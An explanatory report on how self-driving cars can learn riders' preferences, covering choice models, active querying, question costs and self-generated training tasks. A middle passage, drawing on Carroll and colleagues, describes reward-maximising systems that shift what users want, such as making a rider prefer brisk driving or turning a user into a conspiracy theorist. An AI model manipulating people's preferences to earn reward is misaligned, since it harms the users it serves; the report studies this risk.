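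The belief that a car drives like oneself also seems to matter less here. People who thought a car drove like them trusted it more (a correlation of 0.16) and rated it as more competent (0.27). These correlations don't measure the same thing as the 0.86 in Basu and colleagues' study, but they are much too small to suggest that riders want a car that drives like them.

MAVERIC cannot yet work out how far to shift the car's driving style from a given person's own. Schrum and colleagues found that conscientious people tended to rate the cautious version above the copy of their own style, and that people who described themselves as fast drivers tended to favour the aggressive one. They call this analysis exploratory, and it involved many correlations on only 24 people. They also tested only one size of step, 15 points on a questionnaire that runs from 11 to 55, so someone who wanted a slightly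 calmer version of their own driving had to choose between no change and a shift of a third of the scale.

A car that faithfully copies its rider's driving can also break the speed limit. Average speeds in the test group ranged from about 55 to 79 miles per hour, where the limit was 55.

### What each kind of evidence is good for

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from what people do, from stated preferences, which people report. A rider's own driving is the classic revealed preference. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the model that most AI researchers use to interpret such behaviour. It assumes that people usually choose what they value most but make random mistakes:

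probability of choosing an option ∝ exp(β × value of that option)

When the number β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β rises, they pick the best option more reliably.

If a driver in the earlier motorway merge has weights of 1, 1 and 1, the brisk merge has a penalty of 6 and the gentle one 10. With β at 0.5, the model predicts that she will merge briskly 88% of the time. A system that watches her drive through enough different junctions can estimate her weights very precisely. But if her weights as a passenger are 0.3, 1 and 2, that estimate will be wrong when she rides, and another year of watching her drive will not improve it, because the model allows only for random error and the difference between driving and riding is systematic.

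She may want a different ride as a passenger even if her weights haven't changed. Passengers often can't anticipate braking, so suppose a jolt feels three times as bad to her when she isn't driving. With weights still at 1, 1 and 1, the brisk merge now gets a penalty of 0 + 12 + 2 = 14 and the gentle one 8 + 3 + 1 = 12, so she wants the gentle merge. The car has learned the right weights but applied them to the discomfort she feels as a driver, not as a passenger. Whether or not her weights have changed, the car can reasonably use her driving as a first guess at how she wants to be driven, but shouldn't rely on it as the final estimate.

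Riders' stated wishes are most useful when they reveal facts the car cannot observe, such as whether the rider is late or on holiday. They are less useful for the details of driving. Riders can't ask the car to shift away from trucks if they never notice it doing so, and their descriptions of their own driving style may reflect self-image more than experience.

Reactions during a ride are the most relevant evidence of how riders want to be driven, because no other evidence comes from being driven, but they are easy to misread. Rain and oncoming trucks lower the ratings of some styles, so a car that learned only from wet evenings would estimate its rider's preferences differently. Riders react to the car's decisions as well as its movement. In the motorway study, employees who did not choose the automated style were much less comfortable with its choice of lane than those who did (−1.21 against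 0.21), a difference that a weight on jerk cannot capture.

Some of these reactions form only when somebody asks for them. In a trial run, Vasile and colleagues found that people could take up to a minute to rate a moment of driving and sometimes changed the rating while explaining it. The way a car prompts riders for ratings can therefore affect their answers, which is one reason the design of queries matters.

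### Which preference should count?

Better evidence would not settle everything, because what a rider wants now may differ from what they would want after more experience, and both may differ from what would be good for them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that preferences should be the final target for AI systems. They argue that people work out what they prefer from reasons and values, such as wanting to arrive on time or not wanting to be sick, rather than from a finished list of preferences. What people prefer can therefore change with their reasons and the situation.

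Sometimes a person's reasons don't settle which of two options is better, yet the person doesn't consider them equal. A weighted sum can't represent this, because it always scores one ride higher or both exactly the same. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a system serving someone across many situations should follow standards that fit its role, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

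The obvious role for a self-driving car is that of a chauffeur. A good chauffeur brakes early, slows down if a passenger looks ill, and asks whether there is any hurry, rather than imitating how the passenger drives. This comparison fits the experiments rather well.

The first of two good replies comes from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves, who accept a single reward function for narrow decisions in which people are willing to trade one value against another, such as time against comfort. Their criticism is therefore weak when a rider is choosing how to be driven on a single trip, and stronger when the car builds a profile from a few early trips and applies it for years.

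The other reply is that somebody has to write the chauffeur's standards. If the engineers write them, riders again have no say in how the car drives. Riders like the fifth of Schrum and colleagues' participants who liked the aggressive version will get a cautious car because good chauffeurs are cautious. Negotiating the standards could prevent this, but only if such riders take part.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest following informed preferences where possible, meaning those a person would have after learning more and thinking it over. For example, most participants in the motorway study did not know when German law allows a car to overtake on the right. Those who chose the automated style rated the safety of these manoeuvres at 2.60, and the others rated it at 0.45. Both groups' ratings partly reflected their beliefs about the law, so a sentence of explanation on a screen might have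 changed some of the scores.

Even a well-informed rider can prefer a setting that is worse for him. Suppose a rider always asks for the sporty setting, reads email on the way and arrives feeling sick. He knows the cause and still prefers the sporty setting, though the gentle one would be better for him, at least for the next hour. A car that overruled him would be treating him like a child, whereas a decent chauffeur would mention the problem once and then drive as asked.

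### The rider who gets used to the default

All of this assumes that the car learns what riders want without changing it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study systems that do change what people want. In their model, a person's state of mind, θ, can shift over time, partly because of what the system does. Each state has its own reward function, so the same person can score the same ride differently in March and in June. A designer then has to decide which of the person's reward functions to use.

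Suppose a new rider likes gentle rides and gets a car that is brisk by default. (The numbers here are made up.) At first she gives a gentle ride 5 points and a brisk one −3. After three brisk rides she is used to it, and from then on she gives brisk rides 8 points and gentle ones 2. Over 20 trips, the totals are:

| Whose scores count | 20 gentle trips | 20 brisk trips |
|---|---|---|
| The rider as she is on each trip | 100 | **127** |
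| The rider as she was at the start | **100** | −60 |
| The rider once she is used to brisk driving | 40 | **160** |

A system that maximises the rider's scores as she gives them will choose the brisk style, because her higher ratings after her taste changes outweigh the three bad ratings at the start. This can happen without anyone intending it, since changing her taste is one more way to earn reward. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a system that can turn a user into a conspiracy theorist. He hates his first exposure to conspiracy theories but enjoys every later one, so the system earns the most reward by converting him.

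Scoring everything by her original taste removes this incentive but creates a problem that Carroll and colleagues call lock-in. A nervous first-time rider would still get an overcautious car long after she had stopped being nervous. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose scores count. Each either rewards some influence that people would object to or restricts influence so tightly that the best policy is often to do nothing. A car cannot do nothing, because it has to join the motorway somehow, and the rider will get used to whatever it does by default.

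The table cannot show whether her change of taste was a good thing, because the same numbers could describe a rider who has lost a groundless fear or one who has stopped noticing a real risk. Carroll and colleagues note that their own example could be retold with identical mathematics so that the influence looks welcome. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues similarly about AI in general that satisfied preferences alone cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that has shaped what they want.

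Peng and colleagues suggest that adaptable riders may not need much personalisation. But if riders adapt to whatever they are given, the choice of default becomes more important, because it influences what they later say they like. A company that finds its customers happy after six months knows that they can live with the default, but not whether they would have been happier with another one.

The worry can be overstated. Getting used to late braking is less serious than becoming a conspiracy theorist, and there is still little evidence that riders change much. In the motorway study, trust in automated systems rose only from 3.47 to 3.64 out of 5 after one ride.

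The incentive also depends on how engineers train the car. A system that estimates a rider's weights once and then drives accordingly gains nothing by changing her preferences, and its main risk is lock-in. The concern is with a system that learns from months of ratings. In the example, the brisk default benefits the system only from the twelfth trip, so a system that planned only ten trips ahead would have no incentive to change her preferences. Carroll and colleagues regard a shorter horizon as a useful but imperfect remedy, since it can create other incentives to influence people.

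They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count when somebody changes. Driving style is a relatively easy case, since most choices are small and the rider can reverse them. During a ride, the rider's present preference has the strongest claim. A rider who wants the car to slow down is the one feeling its motion, and slowing down delays her by a few minutes at most.

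A rider's present preference should count for less in choosing the long-term setting, because first-ride nerves and habit can both distort it. The best judge of that setting is the same rider after she has spent time with each style. The car would therefore have to offer her the gentle ride again occasionally, even when she rates the brisk one very highly.

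## How should a car ask riders what they want, and what does asking cost?

The most dependable way for a car to ask riders what they want is usually to have them choose between two manoeuvres they have just felt. The question is worth asking only if the answer could change how the car drives. Even a good question interrupts the rider, and the rider may hate one of the manoeuvres. For someone who travels every day, the benefit on later trips far outweighs these drawbacks, but for someone who travels once, it may not. A car that asks efficiently will therefore learn much more about its regular riders' preferences than about its occasional riders'.

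### Five ways to ask

| | What the car learns | What the rider has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Direct setting, such as a comfort slider | A preferred level, in the designers' units | Know in advance how each level feels |
| Rating, such as three stars for a merge | How good one manoeuvre was | Keep to the same scale from ride to ride |
| Choice between two manoeuvres | Which was better, but not by how much | Feel or picture both |
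| Correction, such as "brake earlier" | Which way to change | Notice the problem and describe it |
| Taking over the controls | That the car's plan was unacceptable, and what the person did instead | Watch constantly and drive well |

A rating can carry more information than a choice between two options, but Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) argue in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* that people cannot reliably put a number on what a robot does. A rider might give four stars because the merge was smooth or because they were in a good mood. A choice avoids this problem because the rider only has to remember two manoeuvres and pick one. On a real road, that choice is still imperfect evidence because the two merges never happen in the same traffic.

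Corrections are easy to give, but Hejna and Sadigh (2022) point out in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* that it is often unclear how a system should turn a physical correction or a spoken instruction into a change in the reward function. "Brake earlier" could mean that the rider wants more weight on discomfort or on risk. Either change would fix the braking, but they would lead to different driving elsewhere.

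Choosing a setting directly takes the least time, but it relies on riders to predict what they will like, and their predictions are often wrong. Riders can take over only if they have controls within reach, which passengers in the back of a robotaxi do not.

### What one choice reveals

To learn from a choice, the car needs a model of how riders choose. The usual one is the two-option case of the choice model in the previous section:

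probability of choosing the gentle merge = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (cost of brisk − cost of gentle)))

This is a logistic curve. If the two merges are equally good for the rider, she picks each with 50% probability, and as the gap between them grows, she becomes nearly certain to pick the better one. The number β again measures how reliably she picks the better option. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) uses the same model under its statistical name, Bradley–Terry.

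In the motorway merge example, the brisk merge has a cost of 8 for the cautious rider and the gentle merge has a cost of 5.4, so with β at 0.5 she picks the gentle merge 79% of the time. The other rider, with weights of 1, 1 and 1, would pick it only 12% of the time. Suppose the two are equally likely to be aboard, and the rider chooses the gentle merge. The chance that she is the cautious one rises from 50% to 0.79 / (0.79 + 0.12), or about 87%. The calculation is the same with thousands of candidate sets of weights instead of two. The car multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance that a rider with those weights would have given this answer, then rescales the results to add up to one.

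Theiner, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data*, use a slightly different curve, called probit, which assumes that a rider judges each ride with some random, bell-shaped error and picks the one that seems better. The two curves are hard to tell apart in practice. It matters more that both assume a rider compares every pair on one consistent scale. Under that assumption, as Schlaginhaufen and colleagues note, someone who usually prefers A to B, and B to C, must prefer A to C even more reliably. A rider who judges one pair by its jolts and the next by its speed can break that rule, and the car will treat the inconsistency as random error.

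### Choosing the next question

A good question is one whose answer the car cannot predict. Suppose a rider's weights on discomfort and risk are both known to be 1, and the car treats every weight on time from 0.1 to 0.9 per second as equally likely. The tipping point for the original pair of merges is 0.5, so the two answers are equally likely and, if she makes no mistakes, either one eliminates half of the possible weights, which is one bit of information. If the gentle merge took 5 seconds longer instead of 8, the tipping point would move to 0.8. The car would then expect her to choose the gentle merge with probability 7/8, and her answer would provide 0.54 bits of information on average.

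Bıyık and Sadigh's method treats the possible weights as a volume and searches for the pair of manoeuvres that will remove as much of that volume as possible, whichever manoeuvre the person picks.

A rider's answer can also be unpredictable because the two merges feel the same to her. She will then pick at random, and her answer gives no information about her preferences. Hejna and Sadigh had this problem when they moved from simulated answers to answers from real people. Their software picked the pairs of robot movements on which several learned reward functions disagreed most, but the two movements often looked identical to them. Hejna and Sadigh added a "skip" button and mixed in more pairs chosen at random. A car could have the same problem with two merges that differ by a tenth of a second.

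Riders' mistakes sharply reduce how much a car learns from each answer. If riders answer correctly 80% of the time, even a perfectly chosen two-choice question yields only 0.28 bits of information. Ten such questions yield 2.8 bits, roughly enough to tell seven kinds of rider apart, whereas ten faultless answers could separate 1,024. Making a question easier to answer may therefore help more than adding another question.

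### When to stop asking

Suppose a rider is equally likely to prefer brisk or gentle driving, and she answers correctly 80% of the time. If the car doesn't ask, it chooses the wrong style half the time. One answer cuts this to 20%.

A second answer alone leaves the car's chance of choosing the wrong style at 20%. If the two answers agree, the car keeps the style it had already chosen, and if they disagree, it is back to tossing a coin. With a third answer, the car can follow the majority, which is wrong 10.4% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³). The second answer provides 0.18 bits of information, but this doesn't improve the car's choice until the third arrives.

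Let a wrong setting cost the rider 10 units per ride, and let each question cost her 2 units of annoyance. If the car asks everything before the first ride, the total costs are:

| Questions | Chance of a wrong setting | Total cost over 1 ride | Total cost over 100 rides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5 | 500 |
| 1 | 20% | **4** | 202 |
| 2 | 20% | 6 | 204 |
| 3 | 10.4% | 7.0 | 110 |
| 5 | 5.8% | 10.6 | 68 |
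| 13 | 0.7% | 26.1 | **33** |

The second and third questions together cost 4 units and save 0.96 units per ride, so they are worth asking only if the rider takes at least five rides. The car can also skip the third question when the first two answers agree, which happens 68% of the time. Over 100 rides, the best number of questions is 13.

A rider who takes one trip therefore gets one question and a 20% chance of the wrong style, while a rider who takes a hundred gets 13 questions and a less than 1% chance. This difference can arise without anyone intending it, because it results from correctly weighing the burden of questions against the risk of the wrong style for each rider.

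Using earlier riders' answers can make things worse for riders with less common preferences. Suppose those answers show that 70% of people prefer gentle driving. Driving everyone gently without asking is wrong 30% of the time, at an average cost of 3 units per ride. Asking one question would still reduce the error to 20%, but the total cost would be 4 units, 2 for the question and 2 for the remaining errors. The cheapest policy for one-off riders is now to ask nothing, so everyone who prefers brisk driving gets a gentle ride.

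*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first presented at a workshop in 2016) studies this kind of decision in general. In its version of reinforcement learning, the system sees the reward for an action only if it incurs a fixed query cost, c. The system aims to maximise the total reward, seen and unseen, minus the total query cost. In principle, it should ask whenever the expected value of the information is greater than c.

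That value is hard to calculate, and the obvious shortcut goes wrong. A greedy system asks what one more answer would be worth if it were the last. Usually one more answer would not change which option looks best, so the system puts its value at close to zero and stops too early, exactly as it would after the first question in the example. Krueger and colleagues propose estimating how many answers in a row it would take to change the system's mind, m, and asking if

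c × m < α × expected loss from settling on the current best option now

where α is a number that the designers tune. After one answer in the example, it takes two contrary answers to reverse the choice, so the left side is 2 × 2 = 4. Settling now costs 20% of 10, or 2 units per ride. With α at 1, the car stops if there is one ride to come (4 is more than 2) and carries on if there are a hundred (4 is less than 200).

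Krueger and colleagues tested the rule in simulation, with no people involved. It never quite beat the best alternative, but it was more robust than the others to changes in the cost of a query. They also show that query costs make learning harder. Over n rounds, the worst-case regret grows in proportion to n^(2/3), compared with n^(1/2) when rewards can be observed at no cost. This is because telling two nearly equal options apart takes many queries, and each incurs the full cost even though choosing the wrong option would hardly matter.

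A car should also avoid asking about what it cannot change. In one test environment, a long corridor forks at the end. Every route passes through the corridor, so only the rewards beyond the fork are worth asking about. Similarly, a car has no reason to ask a rider about a speed bump outside her house if every route crosses it at walking pace. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, describe the opposite case, a fork at the start, where everything along both branches affects the first decision and is worth asking about.

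In the simplest of these problems, the best plan is to ask for a while and then stop for good. If asking isn't worthwhile now, it will be worth even less later, when the system knows no more and has fewer rounds left to use an answer. This holds for a rider whose tastes stay fixed. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, explain why the plan fails when the unknown is a changing condition, such as a person's mood. Even a perfect model of how moods change cannot predict today's mood, so it may never be right to stop asking. A car could reasonably stop asking a regular rider about jolts after a few weeks but keep asking whether she is in a hurry.

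### How few questions are enough?

Researchers have greatly reduced the number of questions, though often by using software in place of the rider or collecting the answers from someone else.

In 2018 one obstacle was the wait between questions. On Bıyık and Sadigh's driving task, the software took 79.2 seconds to find the best pair of manoeuvres to show next. They had it prepare ten questions at a time instead. It started with the 200 most informative pairs it had found, then repeatedly dropped the less informative of the two most similar pairs until ten were left. This took 5.5 seconds per question, so 70 questions needed about six minutes of computing instead of an hour and a half. But the answer to the first question in a batch cannot influence the other nine, so this method may need more questions in total.

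Ten people each answered 150 of these questions about paths in a simple driving simulator seen from above. About 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible steering at a fixed speed. Most people's weights were very similar, but one person preferred a collision to leaving the road, and another saw some collisions as near misses that were acceptable for the sake of speed. Both might have answered differently if they had been riding in the car instead of watching from above.

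That method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features that the designers chose. Neural networks can learn reward functions without this assumption, but they need far more answers. Hejna and Sadigh cite an earlier system, PEBBLE, that needed 25,000 answers to teach a simulated robot arm to open a drawer. At ten seconds each, that is 69 hours. By first training the reward function on ten other tasks, Hejna and Sadigh reached similar performance on most new tasks with a twentieth of the answers. A twentieth of 25,000 is still 1,250, and they consider about a hundred a reasonable number to ask of a person. Software gave the answers in that comparison by looking up the true reward, but they also trained robots on four tasks with feedback from real people.

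*Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reduces the number of questions to ten with a meta-reinforcement learning system called ANOLE. The paper compares working out which task the system faces to a guessing game in which some of the answers are lies. ANOLE allows each possibility up to two contradictions, rather than discarding it after one. It then counts the ways the answers to the remaining questions could still turn out, and asks the question that splits that count most evenly.

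Simulated answers were wrong 20% of the time, the same rate as in the example above. The simple player did as well as ANOLE when every answer was correct but much worse when some were wrong. At a 20% error rate, about a third of ten-question sessions contain more than the two mistakes ANOLE allows for. When a real person answered, only 6.2% of the answers were wrong, and at that rate about 2% of sessions would contain more than two mistakes. But the researchers had told the person which direction the simulated robot was supposed to move in, so the 6.2% measures how well someone can apply a known goal, which is easier than judging by their own taste.

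Of these studies, *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) comes closest to a car asking its own rider. Its simulated car is trained in advance on many tasks with different preferred lanes, speeds and following distances. While driving, the car considers pairs of actions it could ask about, works out how each answer would change its plans, and estimates how much that would improve the rest of the drive. It asks the best question if the estimated improvement exceeds a threshold. Stuck behind a slower car, for example, it might ask whether to brake or overtake on the right.

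Twenty-two people tried this in a web-based motorway simulation. They also tried a car that asked at random and one that asked whenever it was uncertain.

| | Asks when the answer is valuable | Asks when uncertain | Asks at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 8.24 | 10.33 | 8.81 |
| Consecutive repeats of a question | 0.00 | 8.51 | 1.03 |
| Average gap from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
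| "Drove in the way I wanted", out of 7 | 5.36 | 4.73 | 4.32 |

The method asks about as many questions as a car that asks at random, so its benefit comes mostly from what it asks about. People rated it clearly above random questions on every point. Compared with the car that asked when uncertain, the only statistically significant difference in ratings was for asking at important moments.

A plain setting for lane and speed might have worked as well, though. Before the experiment, all the riders wrote their preferred lane and speed on a form, and the researchers told them to answer consistently. The car then asked about eight questions to estimate preferences the riders had already written down. These questions should be more useful for preferences that people can't put on a form, such as how large a gap feels safe, but the experiment did not test those.

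*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes a system that learns from a person's interventions instead of asking questions. The person watches a simulated car on a screen that shows its predicted path over the next second, and takes over if the path looks bad. The system then treats the person's action as better than the car's, both at that moment and at the next few points along the predicted path. Applying the correction to later points saves effort, but only up to a point, because a swerve that is right now may be wrong half a second later. In the driving tests, applying it four steps (0.4 seconds) ahead worked best.

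With a real person supervising, the car completed 76% of its test drives after 12 minutes of training, compared with 46% for the best earlier method. The person drove for 2,900 of the 10,000 training steps. This approach is efficient, but it mostly teaches the car to drive competently, because people took over to prevent crashes and other clear errors, which most riders would judge the same way.

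Two papers from 2026 present ways to estimate some of what a rider wants before the rider gets in. Theiner and colleagues tune five weights in a car's planning software, covering speeding up, braking, cornering and two kinds of jerk. Before asking the rider to compare drives, their system runs 100 simulated drives and scores each by how closely it resembles the driving of a range of people. This saved 10 to 15 comparisons, or 20 to 30 drives, since each comparison takes two.

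The passenger was also simulated. It was modelled on one driver's recordings and always preferred the ride closer to that driver's style. Real riders often want a car to drive more gently than they do, so the head start could be smaller for them, or could favour the wrong style.

*PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) asks people no questions about a new task. Its system learned from 100 human answers on each of a few earlier robot tasks, then generated its own answers for the new one. It did as well as or better than systems that had true preference labels. Hejna and Sadigh's method did badly when given the same small set of earlier answers plus 100 for the new task. The researchers explain that it was designed for roughly ten thousand answers in advance.

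This works because people want much the same things from different robot tasks, such as steady handling and no wasted movement. Riders present the reverse problem. The task stays the same and the people differ, so what earlier riders have in common is the part the car least needs to learn. (Language models that answer for riders raise a similar difficulty, which the next section takes up.)

| | Answers or effort needed | Who answered | What they judged |
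|---|---|---|---|
| Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018 | About 70 | Ten people; simulated users in other tests | Simulated car |
| Hejna and Sadigh, 2022 | A twentieth of PEBBLE's | Mostly simulated users; people in some tests | Robot arms and simple simulated robots |
| Ren and colleagues, 2022 | 10 | Mostly simulated users; a person in some tests | Simulated robot bodies |
| Myers and colleagues, 2023 | About 8 | 22 people; simulated users in other tests | Simulated car |
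| Cai and colleagues, 2025 | 2,900 steps of driving | A person; simulated experts in other tests | Simulated car |
| Theiner and colleagues, March 2026 | 10 to 15 comparisons saved | Simulated passenger | Simulated car |
| Wang and colleagues (*PrefO2O*), October 2026 | None for the new task, 100 for each earlier one | People, on the earlier tasks only | Simulated robots |

Researchers know a simulated rider's true weights, so they can measure regret exactly, which Theiner and colleagues point out is impossible with a real passenger. But simulated riders never get bored, carsick or confused, and their mistakes are usually independent of each other, so asking again helps. A real rider who thinks "comfort" means a soft seat will make the same mistake 13 times, and the car will become more confident in a wrong estimate of what that rider wants.

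None of these seven studies put a rider in a moving car, so the low question counts are good evidence that the mathematics works but only weakly indicate how many questions a passenger would need to answer on a real road.

### Costs that the counts leave out

If a system only counts how many questions it asks, it treats the tenth as no more annoying than the first. Gao and colleagues study a case where later questions are worse, an app that encourages people to exercise and surveys them about how committed they feel. Each survey helps the app choose its next message, but frequent surveys are a burden and can make people less engaged later. The researchers therefore treat asking as an action with delayed effects, and the system has to consider how a survey will affect the person's future behaviour when deciding whether to send it.

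In a car, one such effect would be careless answers. If being asked too often lowers a rider's accuracy from 80% to 60%, a car that follows the majority of three answers would get the rider's preference wrong 35% of the time, compared with 20% if it had relied on one careful answer.

Waiting for a question also takes attention. Krueger and colleagues note that keeping a person "on-call" is a burden even if the question never comes. Supervising a car, ready to take over, is more demanding because the person must watch constantly. Myers and colleagues assume that the rider answers instantly, which they concede may be difficult in city traffic. By the time a rider has looked up from her phone and understood the choice, the gap in traffic may have closed. Myers and colleagues suggest predicting useful questions several moments ahead. A car could also wait until the next red light and ask about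 a merge that has already happened.

Myers and colleagues set their threshold for asking a question at the value that produces the number of questions they want. That is reasonable in an experiment, but in a commercial service it would let the operator decide how much a rider's time is worth. An operator that wanted fewer complaints about pop-ups could raise the threshold, and the riders whose tastes differ most from the default would lose the most.

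To find out that the cautious rider dislikes the brisk merge, the car may have to perform one, which adds a regret of 2.6. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues account for this by counting the regret from both behaviours in a comparison, not just the one the system finally adopts. Theiner and colleagues check every drive their method tries, because passengers may feel discomfort during the bad ones. They found that the simulated head start led to fewer poor trials.

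Some trials would be dangerous as well as unpleasant. Bıyık and Sadigh write that using their method on safety-critical systems would need further research to rule out unsafe inputs. The most informative pair of merges may well include one that no car should attempt. Riders could safely watch both merges on a screen, but they wouldn't feel the jolt they are supposed to judge. A sensible compromise is to use screens for choices about routes and lanes, and real manoeuvres, well inside the safety limits, for choices about motion.

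Answers also reveal private things. A rider who keeps choosing the gentle merge may be pregnant, injured or frightened of traffic, and one who is always in a hurry at 8:40 is probably late for work. Each answer also comes with a time and place. The 13 questions that work best for a regular rider produce a much more detailed record than the single question that suits a visitor, so riders lose more privacy as accuracy improves. The car needs only the resulting weights to drive, so the operator could delete the answers or keep the whole profile on the rider's phone, although even the weights reveal something about the person.

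Silence takes less effort from riders than any other signal, but it is easy to misread. In Cai and colleagues' system, the car carries out its plan unless the person intervenes. That makes sense when an attentive supervisor has the controls in hand, and the system learns only from takeovers, so it doesn't count silence as approval. A commercial service might be tempted to do so, because it could then get feedback from every uneventful trip without asking riders anything.

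A rider's silence is stronger evidence of satisfaction when unhappy riders complain often. Suppose that half of all riders dislike the car's driving style, and that satisfied riders never complain. If unhappy riders complain on one trip in five, ten silent trips reduce the chance that a rider is unhappy from 50% to about 10%. If they complain on only one trip in fifty, because the button is three menus deep or they don't know that the style can change, the chance is still about 45% after ten silent trips. An operator can estimate how often unhappy riders complain by asking a random sample of silent riders whether they like the style.

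Silence is even weaker as a sign of permission. A rider who says nothing during a sharp merge may have tolerated it, but she has not agreed to take part in a test of sharp merges. If the car will try different driving styles on her, the operator should ask her once, before the first trial, and let her refuse without getting a worse ride.

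## Can a car set its own training tasks without misrepresenting riders?

A car can set its own training tasks without misrepresenting riders if the tasks only prepare it to learn and each rider then gives enough feedback to correct it. These self-proposed tasks need no queries during training and spare engineers from choosing ranges of weights. But the software that generates them has no information about passengers, so the car may practise for unrealistic preferences and neglect some riders' actual ones. Regular riders can correct this over time, but someone who takes a single trip usually can't.

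### How a system invents tasks

Meta-reinforcement learning normally needs a person to specify the distribution of training tasks. In *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Gupta, Eysenbach and colleagues (2018) automate that step. Their system starts in an environment with no reward function. A simulated car in such an environment could steer, brake and observe the results, but it would receive no score for its driving.

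The system first develops a set of distinct behaviours, called skills. It picks a number z at random, say from 1 to 20, and acts using a policy that has z as an input. A second neural network, the discriminator, sees the resulting situation and guesses z. The policy earns reward when the guess is right, so the 20 numbers gradually turn into 20 recognisably different behaviours. This maximises the mutual information between the skill z and the situation s, which measures how much one reveals about the other:

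I(s; z) = H(s) − H(s | z)

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. H(s) is high when the skills together reach many different situations, and H(s | z) is low when each skill reliably leads to its own situation each time. Twenty equally common skills that the discriminator never confuses give log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits.

The system then turns each skill into a task by using the discriminator as a reward function:

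reward for task z = log D(z | s)

D(z | s) is the probability that the discriminator assigns to skill z given state s. Suppose skill 7 is creeping towards a junction. If the car is creeping and the discriminator assigns skill 7 a probability of 90%, the reward is log 0.9, or about −0.1. If the car is speeding and the probability is only 1%, the reward is about −4.6. The system keeps these reward functions and discards the policy that produced the skills.

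The last step is ordinary meta-reinforcement learning on the invented tasks. Gupta and colleagues use MAML, which searches for initial settings from which a few small updates produce a good policy for any of the tasks. A person supplies a real reward function only after this training, and the system adapts to it.

### Why practise evenly?

Gupta and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, even practice is the safest preparation for unknown tasks. In the simplest version of the proof, each task is a single hidden goal. The learner keeps trying goals until one earns a reward, and returns to that goal from then on. If it tries goal s with probability q(s) each time, it needs 1/q(s) trials on average to find it. If people want goal s with probability p(s), the average over everyone is

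expected trials = sum over all goals of p(s) / q(s)

This is also the regret, because each trial before success costs one unit.

Suppose first that the designers know p. They want the q that makes the sum as small as possible, with the probabilities adding up to one. At the best q, moving a sliver of probability from one goal to another cannot help. The benefit of a little more search, p(s)/q(s)², must therefore be the same for every goal, which means that q is proportional to the square root of p:

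q(s) = √p(s) / sum of √p over all goals

A goal that is a hundred times rarer should get a tenth of the search, not a hundredth.

Now suppose nobody knows p, so the designers judge each search by its performance under the worst possible p. With N goals, an even search takes N trials on average, whatever people want. An uneven search gives some goal a probability below 1/N, and if everyone wants that goal, the search takes more than N trials on average. Even search therefore has the lowest worst-case regret.

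Mutual information is also highest when the skills reach every goal equally often and each skill leads to exactly one goal. So in theory, making skills distinguishable produces the even spread of tasks that the proof requires.

### Three driving styles

Suppose 81% of riders want a gentle ride, 18% want a brisk one, and 1% want a very slow one, perhaps because they are recovering from surgery. The square roots of these shares are 0.9, 0.42 and 0.1, which add up to 1.42. Under the square-root rule, the car therefore tries the three styles with probabilities of about 63%, 30% and 7%. The table shows how many trials each type of rider should expect before the car finds the right style.

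| How the car searches | Gentle (81% of riders) | Brisk (18%) | Very slow (1%) | Average over all riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to popularity | 1.2 | 5.6 | 100 | 3.0 |
| By the square-root rule | 1.6 | 3.4 | 14.2 | **2.0** |
| Evenly | 3 | 3 | **3** | 3.0 |

Matching the search to popularity does no better on average than ignoring popularity, and it makes the rarest riders wait 100 trials.

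The real choice is between the square-root rule, which takes about 203 trials for every 100 riders, and even search, which takes 300. Compared with the square-root rule, even search saves the rider recovering from surgery about 11 trials but adds 1.4 for each of the 81 gentle riders. The square-root rule is optimal for the average rider and even search for the worst-off, and the mathematics doesn't determine which of them to favour.

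Gupta and colleagues have good reason to plan for the worst case because they assume no knowledge of p. A robotaxi operator with a million recorded trips can estimate p, so it can't use ignorance to justify searching evenly. It would have to argue that riders with rare preferences deserve equal service even when that makes average service worse.

The conflict is also smaller than the table suggests. The proof covers only learners that keep no memory before their first success, so they may repeat the same wrong style many times. A car that ruled out each rejected style would need at most three trials. If it tried the styles in order of popularity, the three groups would need one, two and three trials, an average of 1.2 per rider. A real car couldn't rule out styles quite so strictly, because a rider might reject the right one after a bad trip in heavy traffic.

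The proof makes other assumptions that don't hold for driving. It assumes that the same action always has the same result, which isn't true among other road users. It also assumes that the reward comes only at the end and only for complete success, whereas a rider can say that a merge was better than the last one but still not perfect. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that partial rewards during a task could change the best way to explore.

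They do extend the result from goals to whole trajectories, which are complete sequences of situations and actions. Driving needs this version because a brisk merge and a gentle merge can end in the same lane at the same speed. But the extension rewards only one exact trajectory, as if a rider who wanted a gentle trip to the airport would reject every gentle trip but one.

### What the experiments found

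Gupta and colleagues tested the method on three simulated bodies: a point moving across a plane, a flat two-legged runner and a four-legged "ant". The test tasks were to reach a given position or run at a given speed. With all three bodies, the system learned new tasks faster than one starting from scratch. It also beat a system that had practised by seeking out unfamiliar situations.

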